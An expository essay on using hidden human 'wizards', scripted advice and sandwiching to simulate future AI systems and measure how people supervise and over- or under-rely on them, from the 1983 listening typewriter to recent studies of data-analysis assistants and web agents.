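# Simulating future AI capabilities with hidden humans to study oversight and reliance

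## What is being simulated, and how reliance is measured

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, participants use a system they believe is automatic while a hidden person, the wizard, produces some or all of its behaviour. The name comes from L. Frank Baum's novel *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, in which an ordinary man passes for a powerful wizard. Engineers adopted the method to test language software that could not yet be built. One early study, from 1983, used hidden typists to simulate a "listening typewriter". Researchers now use the method, along with other kinds of simulation, to study how people will supervise AI systems that do not exist yet.

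Researchers simulate future capabilities because findings about supervision go out of date quickly. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered hard exam questions with help from a chat assistant of the time. They learned to trust the assistant's facts and to distrust its long chains of reasoning, especially its arithmetic. Anthropic's web page for the paper now links to a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the company's model Claude wrote largely autonomously over 11 days. A supervisor who still trusted a model's facts and mainly checked its reasoning and arithmetic would probably be looking for errors in the wrong place.

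A stronger system also changes the supervisor's job. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that errors become harder to detect as systems improve, because the outputs look more convincing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how the output that people must check has changed. Older systems gave a single prediction or risk score. Language models give long text or code that often has no one right answer, and AI agents, which carry out many steps without direct human involvement, produce material faster than their users can review it. So a result obtained with one generation of systems may not hold for the next, even if people have not changed.

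### The parts of a Wizard-of-Oz study

*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) is a recent example with most of the usual parts of these studies. It examined how people would respond to an assistant that offers help unprompted. The 14 participants explored a data dashboard in remote sessions of 45 to 60 minutes, sharing their screens and talking as they worked. They were told that an AI assistant was taking part, but it was actually a researcher, called the wizard, who watched and listened, decided when to step in, and sent messages through the video call's chat window. The wizard wrote some messages alone and edited others from drafts by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model.

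The last part is the debriefing, in which the experimenters tell participants that the system was a simulation. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral decisions, told participants that an autonomous AI system was analysing the same material and giving its own answers, and debriefed them afterwards.

Much of the practical work goes into the interface, which has to keep participants from noticing that a person, the "wizard", is playing the AI. In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025), the wizard joined the designer's video call under the name "Agent" with the camera off. Software converted the wizard's typing to synthesised speech and played it in the call.

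The wizard's skill determines how skilled the machine appears. In *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (2025), researchers recruited two physician assistants to operate a robotic cart during simulated medical emergencies and demonstrate "ideal" robot behaviour. This dependence makes it hard to study systems more capable than people, because the wizard can only deliver what a person can produce in the time available. Experimenters can raise this limit by giving the wizard the right answers beforehand, more time than the participant has, or a language model to draft with.

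Drafting replies with a current model can make a study less informative about future ones. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), a hidden operator pasted participants' messages into ChatGPT and sent back replies in the character of a dead relative or friend. The researchers expected to edit the replies extensively but edited them only lightly. Participants were mostly talking to GPT-4 with a person checking its output, so the study is better evidence about that model than about a future one.

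The method once included a test of whether the simulation was a fair one. *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable* (2026) recounts that the wizard was supposed to be temporary. Developers collected data from the first sessions, then replaced the wizard's work with code piece by piece, checking each time that the whole system performed no worse, until no wizard remained. The paper argues that research on human-robot interaction has largely lost this purpose. A study of a system that nobody can yet build cannot use this test, at least until the system exists.

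### Hidden person, scripted advice, open role-play

The cases in the following sections use three kinds of simulation, and the differences between them decide what each can measure.

A hidden person can respond to anything a participant does, whether by answering a follow-up question, noticing confusion, or recovering from a misunderstanding, which makes this method the natural choice for open-ended work. However, no two participants interact with quite the same system. If one follows a bad suggestion and another does not, this may be due to differences in the suggestions as much as differences between the participants.

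Scripted advice is output that the experimenter fixes in advance and presents as coming from an AI system or robot. Every participant meets the same errors at the same points, so the experimenter can count how often people accept them. But a script can't provide a justification when a participant asks for one. Some studies with scripted advice still have a person behind the scenes. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, a confederate triggered robotic-sounding voice recordings in a set order, with no discretion over their content. The practice is common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and found that seven used a simulated AI.

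In open role-play, everyone knows that people are playing the AI or imagining its output. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) notes that some writers treat the Wizard-of-Oz technique as a special case of role-playing, and the boundary between the two is blurred. For studying reliance, though, what participants believe matters a great deal. Someone who knows that a colleague is playing the AI can still find out which information a supervisor would ask for, or when checking the work would take longer than doing it. Their confidence in the "AI" is much less informative, because it is partly confidence in the colleague.

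### Sandwiching: a real model and restricted people

Another way to study the supervision of a stronger system is to leave the system unchanged and limit the supervisors. This approach comes from work on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check alone. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a version that became known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a real model is stronger than the participants but weaker than experts who know the right answers. The participants work without any help from the experts, who grade the result at the end.

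Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022, with an answer key in place of the experts. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, participants alone averaged 57%, the model at its best scored 66%, and participants who could chat with the model reached 75%. On questions about a 5,000-word story, with five minutes to answer, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. The result was encouraging for its time, since people using an unreliable model did better than either did alone. More worryingly, participants sometimes accepted the model's confident false claims, and on the MMLU questions where their pooled confidence was highest, at 99%, they were right 81% of the time.

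A clear advantage of sandwiching over every kind of simulation is that it uses a model's real errors, so their pattern and plausibility are real too. But it only works on tasks where the model performs better than the participants and worse than experts. Even in 2022, the gap between participants and experts was not wide, and Bowman and colleagues excluded two of their ten participants because those two outscored the model unaided. As models approach and pass the experts, fewer tasks will qualify, and researchers who want to study more advanced capabilities will have to simulate them.

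### Trust, reliance and automation bias

All of these studies need a way to judge whether people supervised well. The oldest approach is to ask participants how much they trust the system. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) adopts John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they stand to lose. Reliance is the behavior of acting on the system's output. The paper illustrates the difference with a bank adviser. A client may distrust the adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

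*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) argues that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers to a questionnaire about relying on the system correlated moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = .425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. A study that reports only trust scores therefore leaves most of the variation in reliance unexplained.

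Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. The distinction goes back to Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), which called overreliance "misuse" of automation and underreliance "disuse". It linked misuse to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions.

Automation bias is one explanation of overreliance. It is the tendency to use an automated aid as a shortcut instead of carefully seeking and weighing evidence oneself (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Their paper, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better.

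Skitka and colleagues found that people with the automated aid made two kinds of error: commission errors, in which they acted on wrong advice from the aid, and omission errors, in which they missed a problem because the aid did not flag it. An experimenter who scripts only wrong recommendations for a simulated system cannot observe omission errors. Observing them requires a script that includes problems the system does not flag.

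A related idea is complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little while having other things to do. In their review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. They found it in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. A laboratory session in which the participant only has to check the AI will therefore probably understate complacency. Mitchell and colleagues expect complacency and automation bias among people who must pursue their own goals while approving one request after another from the AI agents they oversee.

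Overreliance is a behaviour, and automation bias is one explanation of the thinking behind it. If a radiologist examines a scan carefully but misses the AI's error and accepts its reading, they have overrelied on the AI without showing any sign of automation bias. A study that only counts decisions cannot distinguish this radiologist from one who accepted the reading without looking at the scan.

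### A worked example

Suppose a user makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from an AI system that is right 80 times. The user follows 76 of the 80 right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | User follows | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| AI is wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Agreement is 90/100, or 90%. Overreliance is 14/20, or 70%, and underreliance is 4/80, or 5%. Because these are yes-or-no decisions, rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one, so the user ends with 76 + 6 = 82 correct decisions, two more than the AI would have made unsupervised.

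Two supervisors who each agree with a tool 90% of the time can differ widely in how many of its errors they catch. Suppose the tool gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. A supervisor who follows all 80 right answers and 10 wrong ones makes 90 correct decisions. One who follows 70 right answers and all 20 wrong ones catches no errors and makes 70 correct decisions. Yet eight of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis examined used agreement as a measure. Thirteen reported overreliance separately.

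The results often look worse when they are split by whether the advice was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7% of the time when it came with one.

The example also shows why a good supervisor of today's system may be a poor one for its successor. Suppose the AI improves until it is right 95 times in 100, and the user still follows 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. The user now makes about 92 correct decisions, three fewer than the AI alone. With these habits, the user rejects more right answers than wrong ones once the AI's accuracy exceeds about 86%. This assumes that the remaining errors are no harder to spot than the old ones, which Ibrahim and colleagues give reason to doubt.

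A more accurate system also gives the experimenter fewer errors to observe. At 95% accuracy, 100 decisions would contain only about five, which is a practical reason to plant errors. Schemmer and colleagues used a real classifier that distinguished fake hotel reviews from genuine ones with 86% accuracy, but chose the 16 reviews for each participant so that half of the advice was wrong. This gives better statistics on errors, but makes the adviser much less accurate than the actual classifier.

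### Why unaided accuracy matters

The table above doesn't show whether the AI helped, because that depends on what the user would have decided without it. The same table could come from a novice who would have been right 60 times alone or an expert who would have been right 90 times.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the advice | 60 | 90 |
| Right at first, then switched to wrong advice | 0 of 6 | 14 of 20 |
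| Wrong at first, then switched to right advice | 22 of 26 | 6 of 10 |
| Right in the end | 82 | 82 |

The novice and the expert both show overreliance of 70%. But the 14 wrong answers the novice followed matched the novice's own mistakes, and the novice made 22 more correct decisions with the advice than without it. The expert gave up 14 correct answers and made eight fewer correct decisions than with no AI. The two would look identical in an experiment that recorded only final decisions.

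For this reason, Schemmer and colleagues ask participants to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. They discard cases where the first decision matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or already agreed with it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same rule. The remaining cases give two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong decisions that the person corrects after right advice, which is 85% for the novice here and 60% for the expert. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right decisions that the person keeps after wrong advice, which is 100% for the novice and 30% for the expert.

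In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, with 200 participants, people who saw advice without explanations kept 72% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, but accepted only 30% of the advice that would have corrected a wrong answer. Underreliance was therefore the larger failure. The 28% of right answers that people abandoned can't be compared directly with the roughly 60% in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, because Schemmer and colleagues count only cases in which the person started out right.

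Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, go further and object to the usual definition of overreliance itself. They point to experiments in which people with AI advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. That suggests people should have followed the AI more, yet by the usual count the main source of loss was that they accepted its wrong answers. Their alternative starts from a single probability:

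reliance level = P(final choice is the AI's | the AI's choice differs from the person's own)

They compare this level with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between the person's answer and the AI's. Someone above the ideal level overrelies, and someone below it underrelies. The novice and the expert in the example went with the AI at nearly the same rate, in 22 of 32 disagreements (69%) and 20 of 30 (67%) respectively. But a perfect judge of each case would have sided with the AI in 26 of the novice's disagreements and only 10 of the expert's, so by this standard the novice underrelied and the expert heavily overrelied.

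This seems the better guide to whether someone should generally defer more or less. The plain count of accepted errors is still useful for supervising AI systems, because a single accepted error can be enough to cause harm. The following sections use that count, so "overreliance" there means following the system when it is wrong.

Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real settings people don't make a first decision without the AI, and that people may cling to an answer once they have given it. Experimenters can instead measure unaided accuracy on a separate group of people or set of cases, but this shows only whether the AI helped on average, not which decisions it changed. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies asked for a first decision.

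### When there is no single answer to accept

All of these measures assume that a person accepts or rejects advice as a whole. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this assumption does not hold for chat assistants. A user may take one paragraph of a reply and discard the next, or accept the argument and reject the recommendation. Influence builds up over many turns, and for personal advice or creative work there may be no agreed right answer. They suggest measuring how much of the output the user keeps in their own text, whether the user opens the sources, and whether the user reaches their goal. For fluent, persuasive outputs, they recommend controlled studies with planted errors, so the experimenter again decides in advance where the system will fail.

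In a think-aloud study, participants voice their thoughts while they do a task. When a participant accepts a planted error, the recording can show whether they checked the work and missed the error or never checked at all, provided the experimenter follows rules about when to prompt and what to ask.

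## The listening typewriter of 1983

In the early 1980s, computers could not take dictation reliably. Three IBM researchers, Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz, wanted to know whether an imperfect dictation machine would still be useful for writing letters. They simulated one and published the results as *Composing letters with a simulated listening typewriter* (1983). Speech recognition is now in everyday use, so we can compare what the simulation suggested with what happened later.

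Participants dictated into a microphone while a skilled typist in another room listened and typed each word into a terminal connected to an IBM mainframe. The words appeared on the participant's screen. Participants could also make simple corrections by voice. *The Wizard of Oz* (Green and Wei-Haas, 1985) reports that saying "nuts" erased the last word and "nuts 5" erased the last five. The visible text was the main difference from a dictating machine. Ordinary dictation spares a writer the work of spelling and handwriting, but *Evaluating speech-based composition methods* (Reece and Cumming) points out that it leaves no visible record to refer back to.

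The experimenters varied two limits that they expected a real recogniser to have. Depending on the condition, participants either had to pause between words or could speak continuously, and the machine either had an unlimited vocabulary or displayed only the words on a fixed list. With a fixed list, a word that the typist heard correctly might still not appear on the screen.

Gould and colleagues tested novices and people experienced in dictation. They compared the simulated machine with dictating a letter to a person and with writing it by hand, including the time for editing. They concluded that people could probably compose letters with a listening typewriter at least as efficiently as by the other two methods. They also thought that a machine requiring pauses between words could be useful if its vocabulary was large. This mattered to engineers because separate words are easier to recognise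 than continuous speech. Cohen and Oviatt (1994), in *The Role of Voice in Human-Machine Communication*, add that users were as satisfied with the simulated machine as with the other methods.

Gould's earlier research on dictation helps explain why a crude machine could compete. *Writing, dictating, and speaking letters* (1978) found that planning takes up about two-thirds of the time people spend composing a letter, whatever method they use. A machine that put words on the page instantly could save only about a third of that time, and one that halved the time spent getting words down would save about a sixth.

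Accounts of the 1983 experiment differ on whether participants believed they were speaking to a machine. Green and Wei-Haas describe the word-by-word display as strengthening the illusion of a machine, but Cohen and Oviatt state that participants knew they were speaking to a person. If Cohen and Oviatt are right, the experiment was closer to open role-play than its reputation suggests.

### A faster typist

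People talk faster than anyone can type on an ordinary keyboard, so participants had to slow down for the simulated machine's typist. Murray, Arnott and colleagues removed this limit at the University of Dundee in *Experiments with a Full-Speed Speech-Driven Word Processor* (1990). Their hidden operator used a machine-shorthand keyboard and could keep up with speech of up to 200 words a minute, at about 95% accuracy.

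The faster operator did not make people compose faster. In the first Dundee experiment, participants produced 7.9 words of finished text a minute, fewer than Gould's participants had, and only 38% of the words they spoke appeared in the final document. In the second, 22 participants produced 10.9 words a minute, about the same as Gould's inexperienced dictators. The participants composed 17.9 words a minute by hand, which was faster than people had composed with either Gould's machine or the Dundee one. This casts doubt on the 1983 conclusion about efficiency, although the Dundee participants were students and Gould's were office workers.

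Correcting the text caused most of the difficulty. Participants in the first experiment dictated only a word or two at a time, and the researchers suspected that they were trying to avoid going back to make corrections. The second experiment therefore included a version with no way to correct words, and participants were told to ignore any errors. They spoke more slowly with this version, at 21.5 words a minute compared with 27.0 when they could make corrections, apparently because they took more care to avoid mistakes. In a later comparison, 11 people using the speech-driven system spent about 17 minutes editing for every 5 minutes dictating, and they were significantly slower than with a keyboard or a dictating machine.

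People's opinions of the system were a poor guide to their performance with it. Five retired executives tried a version that accepted spoken editing commands in ordinary English. They composed at 4.6 words a minute, roughly a quarter of the students' handwriting speed, yet by the end they rated the system "better than writing".

Murray and colleagues also tested the effect of the deception. In their first experiment, they told half of the participants about the human operator and led the other half to think that the machine was real. The participants who knew about the operator rated the system higher and were more impressed by it. Both groups used the same equipment, so measurements of trust or satisfaction may depend on what researchers tell participants about the operator.

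### Kelley's calendar program

At about the same time, Jeff Kelley, a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, used a hidden person to build a working program. It was called CAL and let people with little computer experience manage their appointments by typing ordinary English. Kelley, in *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (1984), describes six steps:

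1. He interviewed 23 business professionals about how they kept their calendars.
2. He wrote the functions that stored and retrieved appointments.
3. He ran sessions in which the program understood no language at all, and he interpreted everything that participants typed.
4. He used the sentences from those sessions to write a first language processor.
5. Fifteen more people used the program while he watched from another room and stepped in when it failed. After each session he added the words and constructions that had defeated it.
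6. He tested the finished program on six new people, without stepping in.

Kelley could tell when he was no longer needed by how few words new participants added to the program's dictionary. In the fifth step, the first participant added 55 words and the second added 22. After about ten one-hour sessions, there was little left to add. He had expected that this might never happen, because each new person would bring new ways of saying things. He thought one reason it did may be that people use fewer unusual words when they believe they are addressing a machine.

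In the final test, the six participants stored 87 appointments. CAL handled 97% of them correctly if only lasting errors count, and 86% if every misunderstanding counts, including those it cleared up by asking the user. Kelley had withdrawn by then, so these figures describe the performance of the program alone.

The test also provides limited evidence about how people supervise a program. CAL displayed its interpretation of each appointment as it stored it, so users could check for mistakes. It stored five appointments incorrectly. Users noticed and corrected two, but the other three, all from one person who typed times without a colon (such as "630"), stayed wrong. Five errors are far too few to estimate a correction rate, but they show that displaying an error does not guarantee that users will correct it.

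Three participants who ran into software faults said they had first assumed that they had typed something wrong. A supervisor who makes the same assumption may not report the fault.

The name "Wizard of Oz" came out of this project. Researchers in the same laboratory, led by the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis, had called the method "experimenter in the loop" since about 1975. Green and Wei-Haas trace the new name to a graduate seminar, where someone asked what would happen if a participant saw the experimenter. Kelley replied that this was what happened to Dorothy in the story. In *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, Kelley (2018) recalls that he coined the term around 1980, that "OZ" also stood for "Offline Zero", and that a real curtain hid him from participants. Gould was the main sponsor of his doctoral work and later hired him at IBM.

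### What the wizard has to do

A wizard has to answer quickly. Cohen and Oviatt note that if a simulated speech system is slow, users may repeat themselves while it is still processing what they said before. Kelley had a second screen that showed each keystroke as the participant made it, so he could start working on a response before the participant finished typing. Still, 13 of the people he interviewed found CAL too slow, and it responded more slowly in the sessions where he had to step in.

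Green and Wei-Haas sped up their wizards by storing common messages under single keys. Their students used the method to simulate a home-banking program, and several groups found that two wizards worked better than one. The second wizard could look up the right reply on a code sheet and note problems. Practice runs before the first participant also helped.

Stored messages also make the wizard more consistent, but they cover only situations the experimenter foresaw. When Green and Wei-Haas's students tried to define new messages during a session, they often got them wrong.

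Wizards find it harder to make the mistakes a real machine would make. A person understands speech and loosely worded requests better than the machines of the 1980s did, so a wizard who does their best will simulate a machine that is too good. A wizard's accidental errors may also differ in kind from a machine's. A hurried typist misspells words, which readers can notice, whereas a speech recogniser typically produces a different, correctly spelled word, which is easier to miss. A study of how well people catch a recogniser's errors could therefore be badly misleading if it used a typist's errors.

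Riek reviewed 54 robot experiments from 2001 to 2011 in which a hidden person, the "wizard", controlled the robot. About 91% restricted what the wizard could make the robot say or do, but only 11% restricted what the wizard could recognise. In experiments without the second restriction, the wizard's full understanding of what people said and did may have guided the robot, even if the robot had only a few ways to respond.

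The wizard also has to stay hidden, and a closed door is not enough. In the home-banking simulation, the wizard and the participant sometimes typed at the same moment, and their letters appeared mixed together on both screens. Cohen and Oviatt warn that a reply that is too intelligent may reveal the human. For spoken replies, some researchers used a device that made the wizard's voice sound mechanical, which was also faster than typing. Kelley's simulated output contained occasional spelling mistakes, but none of his participants seriously questioned that a computer was acting alone.

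Published studies seldom include enough detail for readers to judge how well the wizard did all this. In Riek's review, 5.4% of the experiments reported training the wizard beforehand, and 3.7%, or two of the 54, reported measuring the wizard's errors. Without that measurement, readers cannot tell whether the bad advice a participant followed was planned by the experimenter or was a mistake by an overloaded wizard. Riek proposed reporting guidelines in response. Less than a quarter of the studies reported using the method iteratively, as Kelley had.

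### After real speech recognition arrived

The 1983 finding about isolated words may well have been correct, but it soon lost its importance as speech recognition improved. By the early 1990s, according to Cohen and Oviatt, laboratory systems could recognise continuous speech from a vocabulary of about 1,500 words, getting 4% to 8% of words wrong. Today's recognisers take continuous speech with practically any vocabulary, so engineers no longer have to make users pause between words.

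The evidence on efficiency is weaker and more mixed. *IBM voice input package is OK for nontypists* (Route Fifty, 1997) judged that IBM's commercial dictation program would suit one-finger typists but would probably be more trouble than it was worth for decent typists. In *Effect of Speech Recognition on Problem Solving and Recall*, a 2020 laboratory experiment on health tasks, participants gave speech recognition a median usability score of 75 out of 100, compared with 85 for a keyboard and mouse. Neither source measured how fast people compose letters.

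The alternatives have changed too. Gould and colleagues asked whether a listening typewriter could match handwriting or dictation to a person, which were then the usual ways to produce a letter. Most office workers now type their own. A simulation can accurately show how a new machine compares with existing alternatives but still poorly predict whether people will adopt it, if those alternatives change before the machine arrives.

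The Dundee finding about corrections has held up better. Participants in the 2020 experiment complained about transcription errors, being unable to take back a spoken sentence, and the extra time they spent checking. Murray and colleagues had observed much the same difficulties with a human operator 30 years earlier. Language models that can tidy up a dictated draft may since have reduced these problems.

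To check the 1983 result properly, researchers would need to give the original letter-writing tasks to people using a current recogniser and compare their speed with handwriting and typing. None of the later studies described here did this, so it is still unclear whether Gould and colleagues were right about efficiency.

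## A person playing a data-analysis assistant and a web agent

A wizard who plays a present-day assistant has to give expert advice or carry out tasks on the web, whereas the hidden typist of 1983 only had to write down what people said. The main question now is how closely people check the result. In the first of two recent studies, a researcher played an assistant that advised data analysts. In the second, a researcher played an agent that searched for holiday homes and shopped online.

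### An assistant that suggests how to plan an analysis

Two statisticians with the same data and the same question can reach different conclusions, because an analysis involves many defensible choices, such as which variables to control for and which statistical model to fit. Early AI coding tools such as GitHub Copilot mostly helped people write the code for choices they had already made. In *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?*, Gu, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) asked how analysts would respond to an assistant that also suggested the choices. They called this planning assistance.

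Gu and colleagues took their question from an earlier project, in which 29 teams had separately analysed the same soccer data to find out whether players with dark skin are more likely to receive red cards. They used the teams' differing decisions, along with 15 publications on how analysts work, to draw up the kinds of suggestion an assistant might make. They then gave the data to 13 new analysts.

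Most of the 13 participants were graduate students or researchers, and all had rated their own programming and statistics skills at least 4 out of 5. Seven had never used an AI coding assistant. Each worked for about 75 minutes in a computational notebook, a document that combines code, results and notes. To make them reason carefully, the experimenters told them that the findings would decide whether a soccer league paid for bias training.

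Suggestions appeared in a panel beside the notebook. The researchers introduced the panel as a system that responded to the notebook's contents. Participants did not know that a wizard in another room could see their screen and hear them until the researchers told them at the end.

The wizard had a spreadsheet of 32 suggestions, most with an explanation and sample code. One was to combine two raters' scores for each player's skin tone into a single variable. When an analyst needed help with their own code or results, the wizard pasted the relevant part of the notebook into ChatGPT and sometimes corrected the reply before sending it. A loading animation of varying length made it look as though a program was working on each suggestion.

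The wizard's suggestions also had to relate to the notebook, preferably to whatever the analyst had just added. The wizard gave planning advice where possible and helped with code when analysts got stuck or asked for help in a comment. If an analyst kept ignoring one kind of suggestion, the wizard sent fewer of that kind, to imitate a system that learns its user's preferences.

Analysts saw about 12 suggestions each, of which about 10 concerned planning. They adopted 47 (52%) of the 91 planning suggestions that they could reasonably have built into their notebooks. Twelve of the 13 analysts said that the assistant often raised ideas they had not considered. One, for example, had not realised that the skin-tone rating came from two raters.

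Timing strongly affected whether analysts welcomed a suggestion. Nine thought suggestions they had found unhelpful would have been useful at another time. The analysts' expertise also mattered. A professor found the comments on his results too basic. Three analysts ignored suggestions about unfamiliar methods, and two others tried to understand such suggestions but stayed confused. Help with code was more popular than planning advice, probably because it saved analysts time without requiring them to reconsider their approach.

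One analyst showed both distraction and signs of overreliance. She became so curious about how the assistant worked that she kept writing notes in her notebook to see what it would do. She also said it had turned her into a "clicking machine" and called autopilot "a welcome path that I could choose." She found one statistical suggestion very convincing but admitted she did not know enough to judge whether it was good. Another analyst, who distrusted a suggested variable, checked every line of the code.

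These remarks suggest overreliance, but the study can't show how much there was. Gu and colleagues planted no errors and did not assess the finished analyses, and such questions often have several defensible answers. The 52% could therefore reflect good judgement or passive acceptance. It may also include things analysts would have done anyway, since one said the assistant "somehow knew that I was going to do this". Schemmer and colleagues would leave such a case out of their count.

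The wizard probably also made the assistant better than real software of the time. The researchers had prepared careful suggestions for a single dataset, and a person who knew the subject chose when to send them. Analysts who accept its good advice may or may not accept plausible bad advice from a real system.

Real assistants can now do much more than the one Gu and colleagues simulated. Theirs showed suggestions in a side panel, and the analyst decided what to copy. One participant wished it would run his usual statistical models and draw the charts without being asked. Coding agents now write and run code, and *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes them as producing complete, executable results autonomously. An analyst who gives such an agent the red-card question may see nothing until the analysis is finished.

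Gu's participants considered choices one at a time, whereas a coding agent may make dozens before anyone looks. The question becomes which choices the agent should stop and ask about, rather than when to interrupt the analyst with advice. The analyst also has to find any doubtful choices that the agent did not mention. That may be difficult, because users in *Looks Fine to Me* often decided whether to look further based on whether the output visibly worked, and a poor statistical choice usually runs without an error message.

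### A web agent operated by a researcher

A computer use agent operates websites and apps much as a person does, by clicking, scrolling and typing. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) simulated one for 20 participants. The researchers, most of whom work at Apple, recruited the participants from within their company. Every participant had used such an agent, read about one or watched a demonstration.

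The researchers told participants that they had developed "a basic browser-based agent" that could take commands and carry out tasks on web pages, and demonstrated it by having it set a timer. A researcher in another room was actually moving the mouse and typing, which participants learned only at the end of the session.

Participants may have suspected that the wizard was operating the simulated agent, since the wizard was on the video call with them and asked about their reactions while operating it. Cheng and colleagues do not report asking whether anyone had guessed. Suspicion could have affected what participants said, as knowing about the operator did in the Dundee experiment.

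Participants typed commands into a chat window and watched a cursor carry them out, half of them on Airbnb and half on Apple's online shop. They could stop the agent with an interrupt button. The researchers decided in advance which runs would go wrong.

| Type of run | Airbnb | Apple's online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous command | The trip is to Springfield, and there are several | The user asks about Apple TV, and there are several |
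| Success | The agent finds a home in San Diego | The agent finds a yellow iPad with the least storage |
| Stuck in a loop | The agent finds no waterfront home under $500 a night | The agent finds no yellow iPad mini |
| Finished, but wrong | The agent selects the wrong dates | The agent selects the wrong warranty option |
| Risky step | The agent pays for the booking | The agent opens a chat with customer service |

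The researchers ran the sessions mainly to check a list of 21 design considerations, which they had compiled from nine existing agents and interviews with eight specialists. All 21 came up in the sessions. In discussing them, participants described in detail how they would like to supervise an agent.

Participants wanted to see the agent's actions on the screen, with a cursor that looked different from their own. But they generally agreed that they would not watch every step in real life, because then the agent would save them little time. Some wanted to do other work in the meantime and read a short summary at the end. They didn't want a report of every click, but they did want to see the agent's reasoning when it made a choice their command had left open.

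Some participants always wanted to see a plan before the agent started, to check that it had understood them. Others wanted one only if the task was long, unfamiliar or risky. If the agent departed from an agreed plan, they wanted it to tell them.

Participants consistently wanted the agent to ask permission before contacting other people or doing anything irreversible, such as making a purchase they could not cancel. One found it "a bit scary" that the agent seemed about to start a voice call. Another participant expected people to stop hesitating over small purchases, such as pizza, once the agent had got them right a few times. One wanted no questions until the final click of a purchase.

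Many participants pressed the interrupt button when the agent made a mistake or got stuck, and usually wanted to follow up with a new command. They also wanted to take over for a few steps and hand control back, or to return to an earlier step without starting again. One said that an interrupt button is "definitely not enough" for someone who isn't watching.

Participants said errors could damage their trust, particularly if the agent made something up. They expected to be more forgiving when their request was vague than when it was specific. They also said they would trust an agent more if it admitted what it could not do or asked before spending money.

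All of this evidence about trust comes from interviews. Cheng and colleagues did not measure trust before and after an error, so we don't know how much it fell or how long any fall lasted. They had also asked participants to focus on the interaction rather than the model's performance, which may have encouraged people to overlook mistakes.

The wrong dates and the wrong warranty were a missed opportunity to measure overreliance. Both errors were planted, and the agent gave no sign of them, but the paper does not report how many of the 20 participants noticed. Participants' use of the interrupt button is real behavioural data, but it only reflects problems they had already seen.

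### Seeing more of the agent's work

Users of real agents describe similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they adjusted how closely they watched an agent to the risk and difficulty of the task, and stepped back as their confidence grew. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers also supervise to some extent in advance, by giving an agent instructions that limit what it may do. These are people's own accounts, so they can't show whether the supervision works.

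Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, a web agent from Microsoft Research that already had many of the features Cheng's participants asked for. Users can edit its plan, watch it browse, take over the browser, and approve or refuse actions it cannot undo.

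One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and made an estimate instead. Only half of those participants noticed, and none of the ones who did got the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

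The real agent was also slow. Participants complained about the delays, and eight of the 12 wanted to leave it running while they did something else. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated agent may not reproduce the effects of a real model's delays. A participant who watches a wizard for a few minutes may supervise quite differently from someone who comes back to a finished task.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so this comparison is rough, and the participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Seeing a sensible-looking process may reassure people enough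 that they check less, even though Cheng's participants wanted to see the agent's reasoning so that they could check it.

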